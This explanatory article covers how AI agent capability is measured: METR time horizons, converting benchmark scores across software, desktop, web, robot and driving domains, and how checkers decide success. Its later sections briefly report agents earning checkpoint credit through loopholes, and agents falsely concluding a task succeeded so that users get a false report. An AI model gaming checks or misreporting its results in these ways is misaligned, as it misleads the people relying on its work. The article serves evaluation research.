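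A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

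### Fitting the curve to individual tasks

METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives very slow attempts less influence. Where there are no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such estimates at 29% of 228 tasks. The agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the human time:

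*p* / (1 − *p*) = e^(*β* × log₂(*h* / *t*))

Here *p* is the probability of success, so the left side is the odds of success. The human time for the task is *t*, and the agent's 50% horizon is *h*. The logarithm is the number of times *t* has to double to reach *h*, and the slope *β* determines how much each doubling changes the odds. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the odds are even.

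Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. Each halving of the task's length multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.82. The agent therefore succeeds at 65% of 30-minute tasks and 77% of 15-minute tasks, but only 35% of two-hour tasks. (Some of METR's publications use natural logarithms of time, which turns the same slope into 0.87.)

To find *h* and *β*, a program tries many pairs of values. For each pair, the curve gives the probability of each result the agent had, which is *p* for a success and 1 − *p* for a failure. The program keeps the pair that makes all the results together most likely. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families, so twenty variants of one exercise do not dominate the fit. The method works because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, which makes it possible to see how fast success declines with length.

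A better record can produce a shorter time horizon when the fitted curve has only two parameters. METR (2026) re-ran the fit for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it crossed the 50% line at a longer task length.

### Getting a horizon from a single score

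Most benchmarks publish only one percentage per agent, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. When a benchmark gives only an overall score, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* therefore assumes a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's own software tasks. It then picks a trial horizon, calculates the probability of success on each task from the time a human needs for it, and averages these probabilities. A longer horizon always gives a higher average, so a program can adjust the trial horizon until the average equals the agent's real score.

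If all the tasks had the same length *t*, the calculation would take one line. For an agent with score *s*,

log₂(*h* / *t*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / *β*

At a score of 50%, the right side is zero, so the horizon equals the length of the tasks. The further the score is from 50%, the more the estimated horizon depends on the assumed slope.

METR checked the shortcut on its own software tasks, where it also had the full data. The shortcut's estimates differed from the full-data estimates by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. It did worse on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. The real slope there is much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut turned high scores into horizons that were much too long. METR therefore recommends the shortcut only where nothing better is available, and asks benchmark developers to publish results for individual tasks.

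### Human times for websites, desktops, robots and cars

The quality of the human times varies widely. For WebArena's website tasks, METR extracted the times from public records of people doing the tasks. For OSWorld, a benchmark of short tasks on a working desktop computer, it divided the lengths of human demonstrations by 0.7236, because people had completed 72.36% of the tasks. This estimates the average total working time needed if people tried a task one after another until someone succeeded.

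For each of 18 tasks in RLBench, a benchmark for a simulated robot arm, METR assumed that the human time equals the length of the supplied demonstration. This is a weaker substitute, because a demonstration shows how long the arm took, and a person using their own hands might be much faster.

The same method can turn the two LIBERO scores from the previous section into horizons. With demonstrations of 16 seconds and a slope of 0.6, the 5.5% for direct gripper commands becomes 0.6 seconds, and the 96.7% for the VIA interface becomes 13 minutes. These horizons still reflect the differences between the two tests, and the slope magnifies them. Thirteen minutes is about 50 times as long as the average demonstration, so nobody has observed the arm doing anything that long.

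For driving, METR used Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two independent apps. The site gives the average distance between disengagements, when the human driver takes over. METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in the city and 60 on the highway. It then counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

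Some of the human time estimates in the reference group are also weak. For LiveCodeBench, METR used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, roughly how long one of its researchers had needed for similar problems when preparing for job interviews.

### What METR found in 2025 and what it has measured since

In 2025, the leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On the computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, so at most a few minutes. But they were growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. Tesla's system improved more slowly, at about one doubling every 20 months.

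When people say that one domain is "behind", they often confuse its level with its rate of improvement. In these findings, computer use had a low level but improved quickly, while Tesla's driving improved slowly, whatever its level. A table of success rates from a single month would not have shown either rate of improvement.

Clumsy controls may explain part of the computer-use gap. OSWorld's developers found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 failed examples. But the controls cannot explain the whole gap, because METR found similarly short horizons on WebArena, where agents can select page elements without aiming at coordinates.

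METR treats each benchmark's result as noisy and relies more on the pattern across all of them. It expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. Public leaderboards also mix agents with different harnesses, which further complicates comparison.

The choice of domain can greatly change the measured time horizon. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, repeats Tamay Besiroglu's observation that someone measuring horizons on chess in the early 1990s would have given computers a horizon of hours or days. METR agrees that horizons differ greatly between fields and expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

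METR's later measurements mostly concern software and AI research. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a new set of tasks, and the new horizons generally lay within the old margins of error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a software horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model succeeded at most of the tasks and few were long enough to show its limits. METR has since marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

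In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. For computer use and driving, METR's most recent figures still appear to be those from 2025.

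Growth rates seem more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed the software data allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move all horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. This could reverse the ranking of two similar models, but it could not produce a gap of 40 to 100 times.

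### One model on two desktop benchmarks

Horizons are most useful when two benchmarks in the same domain seem to contradict each other. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor to OSWorld with 108 longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails, bank records and an earlier report. Two annotators estimated the human time for each task as a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the researchers combined the midpoints. The median is about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld.

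Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from the first half of 2026, scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original OSWorld benchmark. On OSWorld 2.0 it completes 20.6% of the tasks, although it earns partial credit on many more. Human working times suggest that both scores may reflect the same ability at different task lengths, so either score alone could mislead readers about how close desktop work is to being solved.

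The following calculation is an illustration that treats every task as if it had the median length, whereas METR's method would use each task's own length.

- On OSWorld-Verified, the odds of success are 0.835 / 0.165, or 5.06, and their natural logarithm is 1.62. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.7 doublings above two minutes, so the horizon is about 13 minutes.
- On OSWorld 2.0, the odds are 0.206 / 0.794, or 0.26, with a logarithm of −1.35. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.25 doublings below 96 minutes, so the horizon is about 20 minutes.

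Scores that differ by 63 percentage points thus give horizons that differ by seven minutes. But this agreement depends on the slope.

| Assumed slope | Horizon from OSWorld-Verified | Horizon from OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 179 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 0.6 | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 | 6 minutes | 38 minutes |

When the slope is shallow, success changes little with task length, so a score well above 50% implies a horizon much longer than the tasks, and a score well below 50% implies a much shorter one. At a slope of 0.25, the two estimates for one model differ by a factor of almost 80. They agree at a slope of about 0.53, where both are 16 to 17 minutes.

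This does not prove that the scale works, because whenever the shorter tasks have the higher score, some slope will make the two horizons match. It is mildly encouraging that the matching slope is close to the 0.6 that METR measured on different tasks. METR notes that a second benchmark in the same domain can provide a rough estimate of the slope, but warns that the two sets of tasks may differ in more than length. OSWorld 2.0 tasks differ in other ways too. In some, new messages arrive while the agent is working, and others require professional software.

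Smaller choices also matter. If we divided the two minutes by the human success rate, as METR did for OSWorld, the first horizon would rise from 13 to 18 minutes. On OSWorld 2.0, the model also ran with its maximum reasoning setting and could send several commands at once, at a cost of about $72 a task.

Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon on software tasks is roughly 36 to 55 times as long as Claude Opus 4.8's 20 or 13 minutes here. Because Claude Opus 4.8 is the newer model, the gap for a single model could well be larger. Still, the result is similar to the gap of 40 to 100 times from 2025, as one would expect if horizons in both domains had kept growing at similar rates.

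Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis of METR's software data gives a reason not to read much into the difference between 13 and 20 minutes. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. If desktop tasks have the same flat stretch, which nobody has shown, 13 and 20 minutes are practically the same result.

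### A car with 100 miles between disengagements

Tesla's software needs a different conversion because the data are distances rather than passed or failed tasks. Suppose a car averages 100 miles between disengagements, half in the city at 30 miles an hour and half on the highway at 60. The city miles take 100 minutes and the highway miles take 50, so the car drives for an average of 150 minutes between failures.

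If a driving system averages 150 minutes between failures and a failure is equally likely in every minute, the probability of driving for *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/150). This falls to one half at 150 × ln 2, or about 104 minutes, which is the system's 50% horizon. The average is higher because a few very long drives without failure pull it up.

For a car, 50% reliability is of little practical interest, and the result at higher levels depends on the curve used. The table compares a constant failure rate with the logistic curve that METR uses for other domains, with a slope of 0.6. Both curves give 50% reliability at 104 minutes.

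| Probability of success | Longest drive, constant failure rate | Longest drive, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 104 minutes | 104 minutes |
| 80% | 33 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 90 seconds | 31 seconds |

At this car's average speed of 40 miles an hour, 90 seconds corresponds to one mile, and a car that fails once in 100 miles has about a 1% chance of failing in any given mile. The logistic curve underestimates the 99% horizon, giving 30 seconds instead of 90, but overestimates the chance of success on long trips. For a ten-hour drive it gives 18%, while a constant failure rate gives 2%. Part of any difference between a driving horizon and a web horizon at 99% would therefore come from the different formulas used to calculate them.

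METR does not publish 99% horizons even for software. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. In 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated to 99% to show how much the required success rate matters. The best model at the time could do hour-long software tasks half the time, but its estimated 99% horizon was less than a minute.

A deeper problem is that an hour of driving doesn't fit METR's definition of an hour-long task well. METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could easily split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated program for hours qualifies as a long task, because each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Driving is closer to the mathematics problems. A car has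 to keep track of its route and the vehicles around it, but the fortieth minute on a highway rarely depends on what happened in the fourth. A long driving horizon therefore mainly means that the car seldom makes a mistake, whereas a long software horizon suggests that an agent can keep a large piece of work coherent.

METR partly anticipates this objection. It used a separate method for Tesla, and it considers the missing slope less of a problem for driving because the average time between failures is already a valid measure. This is a good argument for reporting the average time directly, but less so for placing the car on the same chart as an agent that writes software.

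Converting distance into time also makes the horizon depend on driving speed. For the same distance between disengagements, the horizon would be 139 minutes if all 100 miles were in the city and 69 minutes if all were on the highway. The car on the highway drives just as far without help, but its horizon is half as long because a human driver would also cover that distance in half the time.

The estimate also depends on how the drivers who supply the data use the system. As METR points out, they may switch it on only where they expect it to work well, which would make the horizon too long. Cautious drivers may also take over when nothing would have gone wrong, which would make the horizon too short. If either habit changed between software versions, the system would seem to have improved or declined. Disengagements also do not measure crashes, which are far rarer and need their own statistics.

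METR considers it a more serious limitation that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo does not publish the necessary data, though it has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017. At 2,000 miles between interventions and the same mix of roads, the horizon would be about 35 hours instead of 104 minutes. This is not an estimate of Waymo's ability, because METR says it is unclear how to interpret Waymo's claim. But it shows that the growth of 0.6 doublings a year describes Tesla's product and is not a measure of progress in automated driving as a whole.

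### Where length does not predict difficulty

The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. METR found that this assumption fails for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in these groups are 1 and 45 minutes, the log-odds of a correct answer fall by only about 0.14 each time the length doubles. Extrapolating this shallow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would tell us very little about what the model can do.

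The long videos might have contained a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed to answer the question. Success fell by an estimated 0.9 percentage points for each doubling in the length of the relevant footage, though the data were also consistent with no decline. METR suspects that questions about longer videos are about as complicated as those about shorter ones, so they do not require more steps of reasoning. People can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor measure of human working time.

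METR excludes a benchmark from its main comparison if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25. It had only overall scores for OSWorld, WebArena and RLBench, so it could not apply this rule to them. For computer use and robots, the 2025 study therefore assumed the relationship between task length and difficulty that it needed to test. METR lists task-level results for the three benchmarks among the data it would most like to have.

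OSWorld 2.0 provides part of the missing test for computer use, because Yuan and colleagues report completion rates for tasks in five groups, based on how long the tasks take people. The table compares the number of tasks GPT-5.5 completed in each group with the numbers expected under two slopes. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks overall. The expected numbers are illustrative and assume typical task lengths of 35, 65, 110, 150 and 240 minutes in the five groups.

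| Human time | Tasks | Completed by GPT-5.5 | Expected, slope 0.6 | Expected, slope 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 6 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Longer tasks were clearly harder to finish, and METR's slope fits the results well. But with only 15 completions in total, the much shallower slope fits almost as well, and the two slopes give very different horizons.

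Yuan and colleagues conclude that the findings about software carry over only partly to computer use. They sorted tasks by how long they take a person and by the average partial score of five models. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76% were hard for the agents (an average score below 0.3). The share fell to 57% for tasks of 30 minutes to two hours and to 44% for tasks under 30 minutes. Even among the short tasks, then, many were hard for agents, and only 11% were easy.

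The percentages for short tasks are based on only nine tasks, four of them hard for agents, four medium and one easy. The average also includes some fairly weak models. This is too little evidence for a precise estimate, but the individual cases make the claim plausible. In one booking task, an advertisement keeps moving across the page. A person can close it easily, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the close button was a few seconds ago. Other tasks require checking by eye whether an edited video looks right, which people can do quickly but agents do unreliably.

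Human time is a good proxy for the number of steps in a task, and the agents used more steps on tasks that take people longer. Human time is a poor proxy for the difficulty of a single step that depends on timing or perception, because people perform many such steps in a second or two. The scale works well for software tasks, perhaps partly because they contain few of these steps. Robot tasks consist largely of them. For example, a person can grasp a mug in about a second, but an agent can fail to grasp it even after identifying the right mug.

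When task length doesn't predict difficulty, METR advises against forcing the results onto the human-time scale and suggests that a plain percentage may be more informative. For a robot arm, that would mean reporting the success rate, the human time and how that time was obtained, and leaving out the time horizon until someone has measured how success changes with task length.

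## Deciding whether an episode succeeded

A success rate depends on what the checker accepts as success. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the long desktop tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 26% of ICLWorld's simulated robot tasks when it received the rules as text. The robot agent is slightly ahead on completed tasks, but with partial credit for unfinished tasks, the desktop agent averages 54.8% and the robot agent 32.3%. This reversal comes entirely from the scoring. Neither order shows which domain is harder, because the models and tasks differ.

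### Web tasks: matching an answer or a final state

*ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) summarises the two ways WebArena's original checkers work. If the task is to find information, the checker compares the agent's answer with a stored one. It may require an exact match, look for required words, or use a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same. If the task is to make a change, such as a purchase or a forum post, a program inspects the final page or the site's database.

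Text comparison can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. For example, a checker that requires exactly "12" rejects "12 orders", and a checker that only searches for the character "5" accepts "15".

*WebArena Verified* reports an audit of all 812 tasks. The auditors clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired checks that did not fit their tasks, and made sure that tasks which change something are checked against the site's stored data. They also replaced the search for matching characters with comparisons that account for the type of value. In one example from the documentation of *WebArena-Verified*, ServiceNow's public release of the audited benchmark, the agent is asked for the number of orders in each month from January to May 2023. It has to answer in a fixed format, and the checker converts "Jan" and "March" to a standard form before comparing them, so an agent doesn't fail for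 abbreviating a month.

Some repairs make the test stricter. An agent asked to retrieve data, for example, may only open the page that contains it. The original checker passed such a run because the agent had reached the right address. The new checker requires the agent to state whether it retrieved data, changed something or only navigated, and it fails the run. For the baseline agent that the auditors evaluated, the new checks reduced false negatives (successes that the checker wrongly rejects) by about 11%. The agent's score didn't necessarily rise by 11 points, and an agent that benefited from the old loopholes could score lower.

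*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the effect of false negatives. GPT-5.5 attempted the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a subset of WebArena with the original style of checker, and people then reviewed every run marked as failed. The agent always had a memory aid that recorded its progress, and in half of the settings it also had written guides to the procedure. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

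| Setting | According to the checker | After human review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, memory aid | 49 | 58 |
| 15 steps, memory aid and guides | 49 | 61 |
| 25 steps, memory aid | 43 | 57 |
| 25 steps, memory aid and guides | 51 | 63 |

In each setting, the reviewers found 9 to 14 successes that the checker had missed, which raises the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Because the number of missed successes varied, the errors also distorted comparisons between settings. By the checker's count, the agent with only the memory aid completed six fewer tasks when it had more steps, but after review it completed only one fewer.

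Because the reviewers looked only at failed runs, their corrections could only raise the score. Any run that the checker had wrongly passed still counted as a success. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), for which experts reviewed 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks, also found that rule-based checkers tend to under-report success. Replacing them with language models is not a simple fix, because none of the 12 model judges in that study was best on all the benchmarks. Tests on live websites often have to use model judges anyway, since the evaluator can't inspect the site's database.

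Two scores "on WebArena" may come from different tests. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes a set-up in which five copies of GPT-4.1 can vote on whether an answer is correct. *Web$hell* (2026) uses the audited version, WebArena Verified, but covers only 789 tasks because its developers could not download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 require. The name of the audited version's difficult subset is also ambiguous, since the *WebArena Verified* paper lists 137 tasks in it and ServiceNow's documentation lists 258.

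### Desktop tasks: partial credit and full completion

The original OSWorld gave each desktop task a pass or a fail. *OSWORLD 2.0* rejects this as too coarse for tasks that take a person hours, since an agent that missed one final check would score the same as one that did nothing. It instead uses an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. After the episode, the checker compares the final state with all of them, regardless of the order in which the agent worked. Most checkpoints are programs that inspect files and application data. Model judges contribute 11.53% of the total score, using yes-or-no checklists for matters such as whether an edited image looks right.

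The table shows the results for the three agents that could send several commands at once. The last column can be calculated from the other two columns, because a completed task earns full credit.

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

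GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have nearly the same partial score, but Claude Opus 4.7 finishes more tasks. Someone who wants a draft to complete by hand might reasonably choose GPT-5.5, which is much cheaper. For someone who wants to hand over the whole job, the difference in finished tasks is what matters, and the partial score doesn't show it.

No general formula converts a partial score into a completion rate, because two agents with the same partial score can have very different completion rates, depending on how their errors are distributed across tasks. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints and an agent passes each one independently with a probability of 54.8%. It would finish about one task in 11 million, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 finishes one in five, so the checkpoints Claude passes must be heavily concentrated in certain tasks.

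Checkpoints also give agents new ways to earn credit without doing the work. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the checker tests only the places along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route. The developers searched for such loopholes and for correct solutions that their checks would reject. Even so, the weight of each checkpoint still depends on a judgement about how much partial work is worth.

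### Robots: conditions, stages and preferences

LIBERO's checker reads the simulator's state, but on a physical robot a person usually has to judge the result unless the evaluator adds sensors. Both simulated and physical tests can award partial credit by stage, for instance one third each for opening a drawer, grasping a bowl and putting the bowl inside.

Stages of a physical task usually depend on one another, which lowers the partial score. Suppose a robot has an 80% chance at each of three stages but can attempt a stage only after completing the previous one. It finishes 51% of tasks and earns an average of 65% partial credit. A web agent with the same 80% chance at each of three independent form fields also finishes 51% of tasks, but it earns 80% partial credit. Partial scores can therefore put the web agent 15 points ahead even when the two are equally reliable at each step and finish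 equally often. This may be one reason partial credit raised the desktop score so much more than the robot score in the example at the start of this section.

*RoboArena* (2025) does not use a fixed definition of success. Evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, run two robot policies (the trained models that control the arm) on the same task, and state which did better. The comparison is double-blind, so the evaluator does not know which policy is which. *RoboColosseum* (2026) reports that RoboArena collected 612 comparisons from seven academic institutions. The resulting ranking of seven policies agreed better with a reference ranking from exhaustive testing than conventional tests at a single site did. But all the comparisons used one type of robot, and because evaluators choose their own tasks, it is hard to isolate the effect of a single factor, such as lighting.

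Pairwise comparisons produce a ranking without an absolute level. A standard way to turn them into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses to rank chatbots. It assigns policies A and B the strengths *a* and *b* and sets

probability that evaluators prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Only the difference between the strengths appears in the formula, so adding 10 to every policy's strength changes nothing.

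For example, suppose evaluators always prefer the policy that succeeded, and the analyst drops comparisons in which both succeed or both fail. If policy A succeeds in 90% of attempts and policy B in 75%, A wins three quarters of the remaining comparisons. A also wins three quarters if it succeeds in about 3% of attempts and B in 1%. Both cases give the same ranking and the same difference in strength, although only the first pair of policies would be useful. First place in RoboArena therefore can't be compared with a web agent's success rate unless someone also measures how often the policy succeeds.

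### Driving: the CARLA score

Driving benchmarks usually combine progress and rule violations into one number. In version 2.1 of its leaderboard, CARLA calculates the driving score for a route as

driving score = *R* × *P*, with *P* = 1 / (1 + Σ *cⱼ* × *nⱼ*)

Here *R* is the percentage of the route that the car completed, *P* is the infraction penalty, *nⱼ* is the number of infractions of type *j*, and *cⱼ* is the coefficient for that type. A perfect drive scores 100. The previous version, described in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, started the penalty at 1 and multiplied it by a coefficient below 1 for every infraction. A larger coefficient means a harsher penalty in version 2.1 but a milder one in version 2.0.

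| Infraction | Coefficient in 2.1 (in the sum) | Coefficient in 2.0 (multiplier) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Staying stuck in a traffic situation for four minutes | 0.40 | 0.70 |
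| Driving too slowly, for each quarter of the route | Up to 0.40 | 0.70 at worst |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Distance driven off the road earns no credit in either version.

CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because developers had discovered that they could score higher by stopping early. The reason is easy to see with a car that hits one other vehicle in every quarter of the route:

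| Share of route completed | Vehicle collisions | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| 75% | 3 | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| 100% | 4 | 13.0 | 26.3 |

The old formula cut the car's accumulated score by 40% for each further collision, so this car scored highest by stopping halfway. Under the new formula, a car with a steady rate of infractions always raises its score by driving farther. Scores generally rose, and CARLA advises against comparing results from the two versions.

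The new score still contains debatable trade-offs. A car that hits a pedestrian but completes the route scores 50, the same as a car that drives perfectly until it stops halfway. Both a scraped bumper and a high-speed crash count as one vehicle collision.

### Driving: the NAVSIM score

NAVSIM tests short plans on recorded traffic. The agent receives the sensor data for one moment and plans the next four seconds, which a simple vehicle model then carries out. The current version, NAVSIM v2, uses the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define it as

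EPDMS = (NC × DAC × DDC × TLC) × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

| Term | What it measures | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision for which the car is at fault | 0, ½ or 1 |
| DAC | Staying in the drivable area | 0 or 1 |
| DDC | Driving in the permitted direction | 0, ½ or 1 |
| TLC | Obeying traffic lights | 0 or 1 |
| EP | Progress | 0 to 1 |
| TTC | Keeping enough time before a possible collision | 0 or 1 |
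| LK | Keeping to the lane | 0 or 1 |
| HC, EC | Two measures of comfort | 0 or 1 each |

In NAVSIM, a plan with a progress value of 0.8 that strays from its lane but is otherwise faultless scores (4 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16, or 81 out of 100. If it also runs a red light, the first bracket becomes zero, and so does the whole score. In CARLA, running one red light on an otherwise perfect route reduces the score to 71.4. NAVSIM's zero applies to only one four-second scene, though, and may hardly change the average over many scenes, so this difference doesn't show that NAVSIM is stricter overall.

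NAVSIM v2 also waives the penalty for any violation that the human driver in the recording committed too. Cao and colleagues give the example of a car briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. This filter prevents unfair penalties, but it makes the score depend partly on how the recorded driver behaved.

Errors in the filter can change a comparison between planners. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after a correction to the official code. The DriveFuture planner rose from 86.4 to 89.9 and DiffusionDriveV2 from 85.5 to 87.5, so the gap between them grew from 0.9 to 2.4 points even though neither planner drove differently.

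An agent's score also depends on which part of the benchmark is used. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that NAVSIM v2 evaluates only one stage on the navtest set. The full procedure adds a second stage, with synthetic camera images from positions near where the first plan might have taken the car. The evaluator averages the scores from these positions, giving the most weight to those closest to the plan's actual endpoint, and multiplies the result by the first-stage score. A score of 90 in both stages therefore gives 81. Results on both sets are called EPDMS, but DriveFuture scores 89.9 on navtest and 55.5 on navhard, which uses the full procedure and selects more dangerous scenes.

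### One drive and one web form, scored three ways

Suppose a car completes its route but runs one red light and hits one vehicle. Its score is 100 / (1 + 0.40 + 0.70), or 47.6, under CARLA 2.1 and 100 × 0.70 × 0.60, or 42.0, under version 2.0. Bench2Drive would count the drive as a failure because it requires a route without infractions.

Suppose a web agent has to change a customer's delivery address. It enters the name, street, postcode and town correctly but types house number 17 instead of 71. Gan and colleagues measure progress as the share of subgoals achieved, normally with equal weights. The agent scores 80% on that measure because four of the five fields are right, but it fails a check of the final address.

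| Episode | Composite score | Strict success | Likely human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive with a red-light violation and a collision | 47.6 | 0 | Unacceptable, whatever the progress |
| Address with the wrong house number | 80 | 0 | Failed, but correctable before dispatch |

The web agent's composite score is 32 points higher than the driving agent's, but the two are level on strict success. A person would probably fail both and consider the drive far worse, which neither measure properly reflects. Human judgement would also depend on details that are not captured in the scores. If the web agent had written "St" instead of "Street", most people would accept the address, but a checker that compares exact text would reject it.

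Swapping the two composite scoring methods removes the web agent's lead. The drive would score 60% if it had five equally weighted checkpoints (arriving, arriving in time, staying on the road, obeying the lights and avoiding collisions). The web form would score 58.8% if it had a CARLA-style penalty with a coefficient of 0.70 for a serious error. Both choices of method are defensible, and the agents' behavior is the same under each.

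Strict success is also measured inconsistently. Bench2Drive counts violations during the whole drive, while many web and robot checkers test only the final state. A web agent can put the wrong product in the basket, remove it and still succeed, but a car can't undo running a red light. A strict driving score may therefore be lower because it covers more of the episode.

### What an outcome score cannot diagnose

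The survey of computer-use and robot agents by Chen and colleagues examined which of its five functions (Perceive, Anticipate, Plan, Act and Verify) 64 benchmarks score. It classes a function as explicitly evaluated if a separate task, metric or signal provides evidence about it, and as implicitly evaluated if the function is necessary but shows only in the overall result.

Nearly all the benchmarks that require an agent to act score Act explicitly, including 29 of the 31 robotics benchmarks. Only five of the 64 benchmarks score predictions of an action's consequences, and at least three of those five score no actions and test models that predict future scenes. Only three score Verify. A checker's verdict doesn't count as scoring Verify, because it doesn't show whether the agent believed it had succeeded.

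A robot that fails to put the bowl in the drawer may have overlooked the handle, misjudged how the drawer would move, picked up the bowl too early, let it slip, or stopped because it wrongly concluded that the bowl was inside. All five failures score zero, but they need different fixes, and the last is especially dangerous because the user receives a false report. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring how often an agent accepts a failed result and how often it rejects a successful one. This is fairly easy if the agent has to state its verdict at the end of each episode, because the evaluator can compare that verdict with the checker's.

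Finding the cause of a failure takes more work. Gan and colleagues had reviewers identify the first error that materially reduced the agent's chances of success and assign each failure to one of 16 categories. Among the 102 failed runs in the best setting, the reviewers often found scrolling back and forth, unfinished searches, premature answers, invalid commands and incomplete forms. Some agents reached the right state and then kept acting. A longer step limit might help with unfinished searches but not with premature answers.

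An agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the difficulty the task was meant to test. If it fails before it reaches a conflicting record, for instance, the run provides no evidence about how it deals with conflicting records. *OSWORLD 2.0* therefore labels runs as "handled", "blocked" or "untested" for each kind of challenge.

Successful runs can also hide problems. One of the side-effect checks in OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent that uploads a project to a code-sharing site, as instructed, also publishes a secret access key contained in the project. A checker that tests only whether the project was uploaded would pass a run that exposed the key.

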